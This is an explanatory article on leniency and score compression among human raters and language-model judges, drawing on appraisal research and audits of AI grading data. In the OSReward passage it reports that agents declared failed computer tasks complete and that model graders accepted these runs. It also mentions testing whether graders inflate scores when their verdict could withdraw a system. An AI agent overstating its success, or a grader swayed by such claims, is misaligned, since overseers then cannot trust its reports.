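# Rating formats and leniency in AI preference and grading data

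## What leniency is and the four ways to collect a judgement

Leniency is a judge's tendency to give scores that are higher, on average, than the work deserves. Psychologists have studied it in staff appraisal since the 1920s. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, because developers rely on very large numbers of judgements about what their systems write and do, and many of those judgements are too high and too close together. A judge can score each answer alone, choose the better of two, rank several, or assign grades in fixed proportions, and a habit that distorts the results in one format may not affect them in another.

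Annotators are people whom a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs. A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model instructed to do the same job. A reward model is a model trained on earlier judgements to predict a score for any new output. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, used all three. Two to six annotators judged a pair of responses to each training prompt. A model grader then scored new responses using those annotations as a reference, and a reward model scored them from what it had learnt in training.

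Much of this judging is used for training. In the usual process, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes, annotators rank outputs, developers train a reward model on the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward outputs that score highly. Some developers now skip the annotators. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, an existing reward model supplied every reward at this stage, and nobody collected new human labels. Judgements are also used to pick the best of a system's several answers to one prompt and to decide whether work passes or fails. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes some tests in which the combined scores of several graders must reach a threshold and others in which every grader must pass the work.

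Picking the best of several answers requires only good ordering, which means the scores rank the items correctly, however high or low the scores are. A pass mark also depends on placement, or where the scores sit on the scale, because this determines how many items clear a fixed cut-off.

### A model of the grader

A simple formula keeps ordering and placement apart:

score = a + b × quality + noise

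Quality here means the score that the item deserves. The constant a is the grader's leniency. A positive a raises every score by the same amount, and a negative a makes the grader severe. The slope b is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one. A small b means compression, the use of only a narrow part of the scale, so that different items get close or equal scores. An accurate grader has a = 0 and b = 1. Noise is the accidental variation from one judgement to the next. The grader rounds the result to a whole point and cannot go past the ends of the scale.

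In *Scaling of Ratings*, Brown and Daniel (1990) describe much the same model in work on how people rate forest scenery. They treat a rating as having two parts: what the observer perceives and the observer's private standard for turning that perception into a number. Two observers may perceive three scenes identically, yet one rates them 4, 7 and 10 and the other 2, 4 and 6. Multiplying the second set by 1.5 and adding 1 gives the first. Brown and Daniel call the added constant a difference of origin and the multiplier a difference of interval size.

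Suppose four answers deserve 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 7. Ignoring noise, four graders would score them as follows.

| Grader | Deserves 3 | Deserves 5 | Deserves 6 | Deserves 8 | Mean | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (a = 0, b = 1) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Lenient (a = 2, b = 1) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Severe (a = −2, b = 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
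| Compressing (a = 6.4, b = 0.2) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |

The lenient grader keeps the answers in the right order but passes three when only one deserves it. If the size of the error is known, raising the pass mark to 9 gives the right result. The compressing grader is harder to correct. Its scores before rounding are 7.0, 7.4, 7.6 and 8.0, which are still in the right order, but rounding turns them into two ties, and then no pass mark can separate the best answer from the rest. Noise can also destroy the order. The answers that deserve 5 and 6 are a full point apart under the accurate grader but only a fifth of a point apart under the compressing one, where a small random error is enough to swap them.

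The lenient and the compressing grader both score two points too high on average, but the compressing grader gives the worst answer four points too many and the best answer exactly what it deserves. For this reason, a should be interpreted carefully when b is far from 1. The 6.4 in the table is the score the line would give an answer of quality zero, not 6.4 points of inflation. At the average quality of the batch, the inflation is 2. Some technical papers also draw the line the other way round. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, predicts the reference score from the grader's score, so a positive constant there means the grader is too harsh.

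Compressed scores are not always high. A grader with the same b of 0.2 who bunches everything around 5.5 would give 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the one good answer would fail. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of research on appraisal, uses "central tendency" only for bunching at the midpoint and "restriction of range" for bunching anywhere. A grader can compress scores simply by leaving some grades unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) illustrates this with two model graders on a five-point scale, one of which uses all five values while the other never goes below 3.

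Strong leniency also compresses scores at the top of the scale. If the lenient grader's a rises from 2 to 4, the scores become 7, 9, 10 and 10, because the last would be 12 but the scale stops at 10. Leniency also preserves the order of the answers only if one grader scores them all. If the lenient grader, with a = 2, scores the answer that deserves 5 and the accurate grader scores the one that deserves 6, the weaker answer gets a 7 and the better one a 6. *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (McNeal, 2019) describes the same problem in promotions, where managers of differing leniency have rated the candidates.

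*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much ordering and placement can diverge in practice. Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their scores all correlated similarly with human scores, at between .47 and .56. A school that chose its grader by correlation alone could have chosen either the harshest model or the most generous, which were 219 points apart on the same essays.

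Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a statistical model of hate-speech ratings that separates a rater's severity from the hatefulness of the comment and the difficulty of the survey question. A scale built from nine language models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as one built from people's ratings (rank correlation 0.916). But the language models had a much higher threshold for calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal.

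### Four formats on the same four answers

Research on judgements about people makes a basic distinction between absolute and comparative ratings. *Is It All Relative?* defines absolute ratings as those made on scales that don't explicitly refer to anyone else, and comparative ratings as those that compare a person with others. Four formats are common for judging AI outputs.

An absolute score is a number or grade for one item on a fixed scale. The grader reads each of the four answers alone and gives it a number from 1 to 10. Every part of the formula affects the result: a moves the scores up or down, b spreads or squeezes them, and rounding and the ends of the scale change them further. But this is the only one of the four formats in which the grader directly states whether an answer reaches 7.

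In a pairwise comparison the grader picks the better of two items, sometimes with a tie allowed. Four answers make six pairs. If the grader's choice follows the difference between two inner scores, a drops out, since it is in both:

difference = b × (difference in quality) + noise

The lenient and the severe grader would therefore make the same choices. The answers would win three, two, one and no comparisons, and a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn these choices into one strength value per answer. But four answers that deserved scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the same wins. Comparisons remove the effect of the grader's leniency, but they also don't show which answers meet the pass mark.

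How b changes depends on what causes the compression. Brown and Daniel point out that comparisons and rankings do not depend on a grader's private standard for assigning numbers. A grader who sees a clear difference between two answers but scores both 7 or 8 can still show that difference in a pairwise choice. If the grader barely sees the difference, the choice will be almost random, whatever the format. Scores alone are not enough to tell these two graders apart, because different perceptions and standards can produce the same numbers.

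A tie option makes compression possible again, though model graders seldom use it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four model graders pairs of answers designed to be equally good. The graders gave both answers the same absolute score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent. A formula for pairwise choices can also include a constant for each grader. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), this constant measures a lean toward the candidate labelled A, which is unrelated to leniency.

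Forced ranking puts three or more items in order and allows no ties. The grader sees all four answers together and ranks them from first to fourth. Here too a has no effect, and the ranks cannot bunch because the format spaces them one apart. This spacing is artificial, so the gap between the answers that deserve 5 and 6 looks as large as the gap between those that deserve 6 and 8. The harm from a small b is hidden, because a grader who can hardly tell two answers apart must still rank one above the other, and the finished ranking does not show that noise decided their order.

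A quota, or forced distribution, fixes or caps the share of items that may receive a given grade. Suppose only one answer in four may pass. The lenient grader must then pass the answer that deserves 8 and fail the rest, which is correct. Where the grades fall on the scale now depends on a guess, made in advance, about how much of the work is good, instead of on the grader's a. If the four answers deserved 8, 8, 9 and 9, the same quota would fail three that ought to pass. The quota also sets how far the grades spread, whatever the grader's b. It cannot rank answers that the grader sees as equal, so the compressing grader, with two answers on 8 and only one allowed to pass, would have to look again or choose at random.

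### Why a high mean does not prove leniency

An accurate grader who reads four answers that deserve 7, 8, 8 and 9 gives them a mean score of 8. This is higher than the lenient grader's mean in the table, even though the accurate grader isn't lenient. A mean reflects both the grader's habits and the quality of the work, and we can't separate the two using the scores alone.

Appraisal researchers were slow to act on this. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that by far the most common test for leniency compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. The test assumes that the average employee deserves the midpoint, but they point out that employers select and train staff to prevent that. A researcher who sees a high average for one person cannot tell whether the rater was lenient or the employee was exceptional. Another test looks for scores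 that cluster at the top of the scale with a tail toward the bottom. McNeal objects that this test assumes true performance is distributed symmetrically, and that managers with better teams would look lenient.

With AI graders, the same confusion can affect comparisons between models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark, measured the leniency of five model graders and found that the gap between them was about a third of the full range of ability among the models tested. A researcher who scores a new model with a new grader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a stronger model or a more lenient grader.

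Pass rates show that a high figure may even be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from two error rates: how often a grader accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects a right one. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the expected pass rate is

pass rate = 0.3 + 0.6 × true accuracy

This again has the form of a and b. The same grader gives a pass rate of 60 per cent to a model that is right half the time, which is too high, and 84 per cent to a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, which is too low. The grader's two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy is 75 per cent.

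Showing that a grader is lenient requires an estimate of what the items deserve that does not come from that grader. McNeal calls comparison with true performance the gold standard, but notes that true performance can only be estimated. One way to estimate it is to average the scores of many experts who worked under good conditions. Averaging the scores of ordinary raters costs less but is weaker, because it only shows which raters are more lenient than the others. If they all inflate their scores, the average will be too high.

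In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected expert labels for 1,019 recorded runs by agents that operate computers. Three annotators labelled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Judged against those labels, 27 models accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. The failed runs they accepted were typically ones in which the agent had declared the task complete. This imbalance is evidence of leniency, because carelessness alone would produce both kinds of error.

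Leniency can also be measured using outputs with known faults. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), model graders checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They correctly identified over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but under 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. If those two limits are treated as exact, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a pass rate of 0.75 + 0.21 × true accuracy. A system whose feedback is valid half the time would then score about 86 per cent, and one whose feedback is valid 90 per cent of the time would score about 94. The graders would inflate both scores and shrink the difference between the systems from 40 points to about 8.

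For some tasks, a judgement can be checked against the later outcome. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, which can be checked by looking for the reservation in the database. Essays offer no such check, and human marks are an imperfect reference. Sunkavalli's human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. The 219-point gap between the harshest and the most generous model does not depend on those scores, since it stays the same when the models' own average is the reference. However, whether a particular model is too harsh or too lenient does depend on them.

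## Rating scales in staff appraisal and what redesigning them achieved

Psychologists have spent much of the past century trying to stop supervisors from rating their staff too generously. At first they redesigned the rating scales, because they thought vague scales left supervisors free to be kind and better ones would produce better ratings. The new scales did reduce leniency a little. Researchers still disagree about whether they made ratings more accurate, partly because studies seldom measured accuracy directly.

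### Unable or unwilling

A supervisor who gives a weak employee 4 out of 5 may believe the employee deserves it, or may know the rating is too high but be reluctant to give a lower one. A clearer scale can help supervisors who misjudge the rating, but it can't make reluctant ones willing to give a low score.

Supervisors can easily make honest mistakes, because they see only part of the work and often rate it months later. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review by a US scientific advisory body, cites evidence that supervisors remember employees by general traits, such as maturity or initiative. When a form asks about particular behaviour, they may reconstruct it from those impressions. But poor memory should make ratings too low about as often as too high, unless raters give the benefit of the doubt when unsure. People can also judge quite well in good conditions.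 In a 1978 experiment by Walter Borman, raters watched videotapes of managers and recruiters at work, and their ratings correlated 0.69 and 0.64 with those of an expert panel. This is good evidence that the raters ordered the performances much as the experts did, but a correlation cannot show whether their ratings were too high.

Raters' unwillingness to rate accurately better explains why ratings skew high. A subordinate may miss a pay rise because of a low rating, and the supervisor then has to keep working with that person. In interviews in the US Navy, most raters said they considered the consequences of a high or low rating before filling in the form, and then chose ratings that would get the result they wanted, such as promotion for a deserving subordinate. Executives admitted similar things to other interviewers. The National Research Council adds that a supervisor might raise someone's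 rating to make up for a small pay rise the year before. It also warns that field research on these motives is scarce. Organisations officially forbid distorted ratings, and few therefore let researchers study the practice.

### Ratings "for keeps"

An experiment can separate the two explanations. If raters give higher scores when pay depends on the scores than when it doesn't, inability can't explain the difference, because the raters are equally able in both cases. Erwin Taylor and Robert Wherry predicted this result in 1951, and later studies are about evenly divided on whether their prediction holds.

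Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments in which some raters scored people for an administrative decision, such as pay or promotion, and others for research or staff development. The combined sample was 57,775. The administrative ratings were higher by 0.25 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. Correcting for noise in the ratings, which hides part of the difference, raised the estimate to 0.32. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the uncorrected difference puts the average administrative rating above about 60 per cent of the research or development ratings.

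Three studies supplied 92 per cent of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave each study equal weight. Weighting by sample size would have produced a raw difference of 0.40, or 0.31 excluding one study of naval appraisals. The effect also varied widely between studies. Jawahar and Williams estimated that 95 per cent of true effects lie between −0.46 and 1.11, and chance accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation between studies.

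| Who rated whom | Studies | Effect of purpose (corrected, in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Field settings | 16 | 0.41 |
| Laboratory settings | 6 | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 8 | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 14 | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 11 | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 8 | 0.09 |
| People observed in person | 16 | 0.41 |
| People described on paper | 4 | 0.15 |
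| People seen on video | 2 | −0.04 |

The effect is largest where real managers rate their own staff and the ratings count ("for keeps", in Taylor and Wherry's phrase). However, the 16 field studies are also the 16 in which raters observed people in person, so it is unclear from these data whether the consequences or the acquaintance matters more. The differences between field and laboratory studies, organisational and student raters, and downward and upward appraisal are significant only on a one-sided test.

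The effect was about the same when raters gave ratings (0.34) as when they directly decided matters such as pay or promotion (0.32), although only three studies tested decisions.

Other research supports the idea that raters want to avoid an awkward conversation. McNeal cites a 2005 study in which raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give the feedback face to face. But another study in the same review found that raters who believed their ratings would affect important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the exercise inconsequential. That study did not assign the purpose of the ratings, so the difference may reflect more conscientious raters taking appraisal more seriously.

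### Leniency as a trait of the rater

The purpose of a rating can explain why scores rise across an organisation, but not why one manager marks higher than another under the same rules. The psychologist J. P. Guilford argued in 1954 that leniency is a stable characteristic of the rater. Kane and colleagues (1995) examined this in samples of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses. They estimated true performance by averaging several raters' scores, which helps to distinguish a lenient manager from one with a good team. According to McNeal, they attributed more than a quarter of the variance in ratings to the rater's leniency or severity. A 2013 study of doctors produced almost the same figure.

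A quarter of the variance corresponds to half a standard deviation, so a rater who is lenient to a typical degree adds about twice as much to a score as the average raw effect of purpose. In the formula from the previous section, purpose raises *a* for every rater, but the trait makes *a* differ between raters, so it can put employees of different managers in the wrong order.

Kane and colleagues expected agreeable people to be lenient, because they want to stay on good terms with the people they rate, and conscientious people to be stricter. Several of their studies found this, but others found very small relationships or none. In a 2016 study, agreeableness affected ratings when raters were not accountable for them, but not when raters had to put their names to the ratings and discuss them with the person they had rated. McNeal looked for another source of leniency in a multinational healthcare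 company and expected high performers to rate others more harshly, but they did not. People who rated their own performance highly were slightly more generous to everyone else.

### Four scales and the faults they were meant to prevent

The following scales all produce an absolute score for one employee. They differ in how much help they give raters and how much of the scoring they hide from them.

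On a graphic scale, the oldest kind of rating scale, the rater marks a point on a line or picks a number. *Performance Appraisal Part 1*, a textbook chapter, gives a typical item for rating communication skills from poor (1) through fair, good and very good to excellent (5). With this format, every supervisor at least considers the same qualities and uses the same numbers. But it leaves "good" undefined, and good communication may mean different things for a salesperson and a software developer. Decades of research found these ratings unreliable, lenient and bunched together, and many researchers blamed the lack of guidance.

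Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced behaviourally anchored scales in 1963 to give raters a common standard. The line remains, but descriptions of behaviour mark points along it. For communication with customers, the anchors might be:

- 5: warns customers about a delay before they ask and gives them a new date
- 3: answers questions about a delay correctly, but waits for customers to ask
- 1: leaves customers to discover the delay for themselves

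Building such a scale takes a lot of work. Developers collect examples of effective and ineffective behaviour from people who know the job, and two or three groups of employees often review the examples. One earlier project on military officers gathered more than 3,000. If the anchors work, two supervisors who see the same behaviour will choose the same number, so their values of a and b move closer together. But a supervisor who knows that an employee belongs at 1 can still deliberately give a 3.

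The mixed standard scale, which Blanz and Ghiselli proposed in 1972, makes that harder. The rater sees the same three statements without their numbers, shuffled among statements about other parts of the job. For each one, the rater says whether the employee is better than the description, equal to it or worse, and somebody else works out the score. The answers to the three statements can combine in seven consistent ways, from better than all three to worse than all three. Careless answers can also show up as contradictions, such as rating someone better than the best description but worse than the middle one.

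Forced-choice checklists hide the scoring from the rater more than other formats do. The rater reads three or four statements that sound equally complimentary and picks the one that best describes the employee. A set might include "keeps careful notes of calls", "gets on well with colleagues", "warns customers early about problems" and "is always punctual". If earlier research on the job found that only warning customers early separates strong employees from weak ones, only that statement raises the score, and a supervisor who wants to be generous can't tell which one it is. Despite the method's name, the rater chooses between descriptions of one employee, not between employees.

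Anchored scales therefore mainly target leniency caused by unclear standards, while forced-choice scales target leniency caused by raters' motives. Mixed standard scales target both.

### What redesign changed

Some of the redesigned scales lowered scores. McNeal cites studies in which anchored and forced-choice scales both produced less leniency than simpler ones. The National Research Council describes a 1973 study in which store managers and their assistants rated 537 department managers both on an anchored scale and by saying how often each behaviour occurred. The anchored scale produced less leniency and less halo, the tendency to rate someone similarly on every quality because of a general impression. However, the raters had helped to develop the scales, so their training and involvement may have contributed.

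The evidence is too weak to show whether any of the scales, even the disguised ones, prevents deliberate inflation when pay is at stake. Jawahar and Williams found that purpose raised ratings by 0.34 on graphic scales, 0.18 on forced-choice scales and 0.03 on anchored scales, but none of the differences between scales was significant. Only three studies had used forced choice and two had used anchored scales, and the interval for the raw anchored figure ran from −0.80 to 0.84.

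Pajo (1996), in *Reference Reports*, tried a simpler change, using asymmetrical scales with more favourable labels than unfavourable ones, for example "fair", "good", "very good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Because raters avoid harsh words, the extra favourable labels let them make finer distinctions. In an experiment using a written description of a teacher, these scales produced less leniency than an unstructured form or a conventional symmetrical scale.

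By then, most of the field had lost interest in formats. Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed hundreds of articles in 1980. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, they found no unequivocal evidence that any one format was better than the others. They called for a moratorium on format research and urged psychologists to study how raters think instead. Others had already complained that the small gains from anchored and forced-choice scales did not justify the time and money needed to build them.

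Reviews over the next decade broadly agreed. The National Research Council reported a consensus that format has very little effect as long as the qualities to be rated and the points on the scale are clearly defined. The Council also criticized some of the research behind this consensus because researchers had used the same procedure to generate the content of every scale they compared, so they were testing only differences in layout.

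Researchers moved on to studying raters' memory and attention, and later their motives and the organisations they work in. DeNisi and Murphy (2017), in *Performance appraisal and performance management*, reviewed a hundred years of appraisal research, with scale formats as one of eight topics. They concentrated on the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and concluded that researchers publishing there had mainly tested ideas proposed elsewhere. A later article, *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, gives their broader conclusion that researchers had learnt something about improving individual performance but still knew very little about how those improvements affect a whole firm.

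### Fewer errors do not mean more accuracy

For most of the twentieth century, researchers judged a scale by whether it reduced "rating errors", meaning high averages, scores close together, and similar scores across different qualities. They could measure all of these without knowing how well the employees had performed.

A rater who picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random would do extremely well on all of these measures, even though the ratings would be worthless. The average would be near the midpoint, the scores would spread across the whole scale, and there would be no halo, because a person's score for punctuality would be unrelated to their score for communication. The accurate grader in the previous section who gave 7, 8, 8 and 9 would look lenient, with scores compressed into a narrow range. A grader who gave the same four answers 2, 5, 6 and 9 would look free of both errors, despite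 badly misjudging the weakest answer.

Studies that measured accuracy separately support this. Gorman, an industrial psychologist who reviewed the research in a set of slides, reports that the relationship between errors and accuracy is weak and sometimes positive, so ratings with more "error" can be more accurate. Halo can strengthen the relationship between ratings and ability tests. One likely reason is that good employees are often good at several things, and a rater who tries to avoid similar scores loses that information. The National Research Council raises the same concern about training courses that tell raters not to give several people high marks, since several people may have done the job well.

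This criticism damaged the case for the redesigned scales, which rested largely on their lower error scores. It also weakens the case against them, because if the criticism is right, error measures can't show whether a format improves ratings. Gorman makes this argument, citing DeNisi, and concludes that psychologists dismissed format research on almost no relevant evidence. Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues similarly complain of persistent misunderstandings about how to measure performance in *Time To Change the Bathwater* (2016).

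Some later studies used better criteria. In samples from 29 studies, forced-choice performance ratings correlated more strongly with other measures of the same people than ratings from ordinary scales did. In a 2001 experiment, Borman and colleagues tested a computerised scale that picks each new pair of behavioural statements according to the rater's earlier choices. Its ratings were more reliable, valid and accurate than those from graphic or anchored scales. Gorman also lists studies in which comparing employees with one another gave more accurate results than rating them singly. Another format defines each quality and gives examples of good and bad behaviour. In a laboratory study with 151 students, it gave more accurate ratings than a control form and did about as well as a training course built on the same principles.

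These results show that format can matter, but they are less useful for estimating how much, because Gorman selected them to make a case and helped to develop the last of the formats. Most of them also tell us more about how well a format ranks employees than about whether it scores them at the right level, because validity coefficients are correlations and don't measure leniency. A forced-choice scale could therefore rank employees better and still pass too many of them, and an anchored scale could lower an inflated average without improving the ranking.

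About 30 years later, Landy thought some of the 1980 conclusions still held, including that rating is more complicated than it looks. According to Gorman, Landy had lifted the moratorium by then.

### Which causes could affect annotators and model graders

Managers may rate staff leniently to avoid explaining a low score to them, denying them a pay rise, harming a working relationship or looking like a bad manager. These motives cannot explain leniency in an annotator scoring a chatbot's answer, or in a model grader. The closest parallel in appraisal research is laboratory studies in which raters see people only on paper or video, where the purpose of the rating had almost no effect. Pajo also found no significant effect of purpose when raters read about a teacher they had never met.

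Annotators may still have reasons to distort scores. Supervisors sometimes inflate ratings because they assume everyone else does. An annotator whose employer checks for agreement with colleagues has a similar reason to give the score others are likely to give, even if the answer deserves a different one. This would compress the scores, and it would also preserve leniency if the usual score is high.

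Liking the person being rated may also make raters more lenient. In Pajo's experiment, raters who said they liked the teacher were more lenient than those who felt neutral or hostile, even though they had only read a description of the teacher. An annotator could respond in the same way to a friendly or flattering answer. But Pajo did not assign people to like or dislike the teacher, so a good impression of the teaching may have caused the liking.

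The causes that don't depend on a rater's motives carry over most easily to annotators and language models. Labels such as "good" are as vague for them as for a supervisor, and one strong impression can affect every score on a form. Stable differences between raters are also likely among annotators, and the 219-point gap between essay graders in the previous section shows that they exist among models. Research on agreeable and conscientious managers can't explain that gap. Memory should be less of a problem because the output is usually in front of the grader, though it may still matter when the output is the record of a long task.

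Honest mistakes can also produce leniency if the evidence is slanted. The model graders in Sun and colleagues' study typically accepted failed runs in which the agent had declared the task complete. A grader who believes such statements will make more errors in the agent's favour than against it, even without meaning to be kind. Better anchors could help if they require the grader to look for proof of the result. A forced-choice checklist hides which options raise the score, which counters a wish to inflate scores that a model grader may not have.

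A developer could easily test whether the purpose of the scores affects a model grader by giving it the same outputs twice, once with instructions that the scores are for research and once with instructions that a low score will cause the system to be withdrawn. The appraisal experiments needed a different group of people for each purpose, but a model can grade the same work under both instructions with no memory of the first attempt.

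## How inflated and compressed scores are in AI data

Scores from annotators and model graders can be far from what the work deserves. Model graders can err in either direction. In two large audits from 2026, most model graders gave lower scores than people did, while other studies found graders that gave high scores to weak papers and wrong proofs. Compression is more consistent and appears in most of these studies.

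### Human scores

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sampled several public datasets that include human scores, among them HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies scored on five-level scales. On HelpSteer2, a predictor that always gave the same scores matched 60 per cent of the human labels, more than any of the three language models they tested as graders. Either people gave similar scores to replies that differed in quality, or the replies really were similar.

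Raters also used the top grade more in some datasets than in others. In two collections of chatbot conversations, they rated replies as dull, somewhat interesting or interesting. They chose "interesting" in 59.4 per cent of ratings for PersonaChat and 34.7 per cent for Topical-Chat. The PersonaChat replies may have been more interesting, or raters may have judged each reply against the others in its collection.

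The clearest sign of human leniency comes from a set of 120 factual answers, 50 of which had the human label "entirely accurate." One of those 50 wrongly stated that an SD card doesn't need a power supply, yet two of its three raters called it entirely accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch give only two such cases, so we can't tell how common they are.

### How steady one person's scores are

The same annotator may also score the same answer differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful prompts are. They paired similar items scored by the same annotator and counted a gap of 15 points or more, on scales that run to 100, as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms.

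The PluriHarms figure overstates noise because four of its seven prompt pairs differ in meaning, and one prompt in each of those pairs should score higher than the other. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 70.8 per cent of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

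In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average, even though the prompt, reply and model were identical. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often people change their minds. They judged that in 25 of the 44, the annotator probably had no real opinion to report, since a routine greeting gives people little to judge.

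In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators were also more permissive. The less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. But the scale's upper limit may explain part of the link, because an annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There is also no independent measure of how harmful the prompts are, so the stricter annotators may not be more accurate.

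### Essay graders that are harsher than people

Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the 12 language models in the Brazilian essay audit that scored more leniently than the human graders, by 30 points out of 1,000. The other 11 were harsher by 23 to 189 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and each model scored every essay three times, so the 219-point gap between Llama and Claude (95 per cent interval 212 to 226) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

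Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays an average of 148 points lower than people did. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays in the sample would have passed under human scoring but failed under Nova Lite's.

Sunkavalli also tested the models against a firmer standard, 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each marked. The provider had withdrawn one model by then. The remaining 11 were all harsher than the raters on all four sets of essays, by an average of 12 to 31 per cent of the scale, depending on the model. The two raters' averages differed by only about 1 per cent.

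Llama 3.3, the one lenient grader of the Brazilian essays, was 19 per cent too harsh on the English ones. The scoring format can also change how severely a model grades the same essays. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some models became much harsher and others more lenient.

### Why the best essays may look underrated

The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this apparently severe compression is regression to the mean, which would appear even with a perfect grader because human marks are partly luck. Many of the essays with the highest marks were marked generously, so a second mark would usually be lower, whoever gave it. The reverse is true of the essays with the lowest marks.

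Each English essay has two human marks, so Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the models with the second rater. Chance errors in the first mark don't carry over to the second, so they can't create a false pattern of compression. All 11 models still compressed their scores on two of the four essay sets, but there was no compression on the third. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical model exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. The compression is therefore real for some kinds of essay, and the figures of 62 and 216 are upper limits.

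### Inflation in peer review and mathematics

Other graders have been too generous, especially to weak work. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Its ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 from the human reviewers.

Weak papers gained the most from being scored by the model instead of people. At ICLR, one of the conferences, papers that people rated 3.5 on average got 2.48 points more from the model, and papers that people rated 7.5 got 0.34 points less. A four-point difference between papers shrank to about 1.2 points, a slope *b* of about 0.3. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the shrinkage, because each human average comes from only three to five reviewers, but it can't explain why the model's average was higher across all the papers.

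The model gave 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected a score that Zhu and colleagues count as acceptable. However, their cut-off of 5 is low, chosen so that at least 95 per cent of accepted papers would pass on human ratings, and some rejected papers would probably pass too.

The evidence of inflation is stronger in mathematics, where experts can establish whether an answer is right. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked four models to grade solutions to research-level problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, and the instructions reserved 10 for complete and rigorous work. The scores from two Qwen3 models still clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale.

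The models differed much less in how well they ranked solutions. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the larger Qwen3 model scored the correct one higher about 69 per cent of the time and the larger GPT-OSS model about 71 per cent, counting ties as half. However, Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores for each solution, which reduces ties. A developer who asks for only one score may get a worse ranking from a grader whose scores bunch near the top.

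The paper also reports that both Qwen3 models gave 53 per cent of wrong solutions a score above the average for the problem. This is partly because the scores are bunched, and a few very low ones pull the average below most of the others.

### From 3 to 98 per cent acceptable

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses with the scores of 33 grader configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings. The workers had rated responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. On average, 29 configurations scored below the workers and four scored above them. The median configuration scored 1.18 points below the workers.

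| Grader, scoring one response at a time | Average difference from workers | Responses scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one model | +1.21 and +1.24 | about 90% |

GPT-OSS's average score was close to the workers' average, but it accepted 17 percentage points more responses than they did because its scores were less spread out and too many fell just above the cut-off. Llama gave almost every response the same score, so it ranked one response above the other in only 5.1 per cent of the pairs that workers had rated differently. Opus and one of the fine-tuned models agreed with the workers' ordering equally often, in about 60 per cent of pairs, although their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

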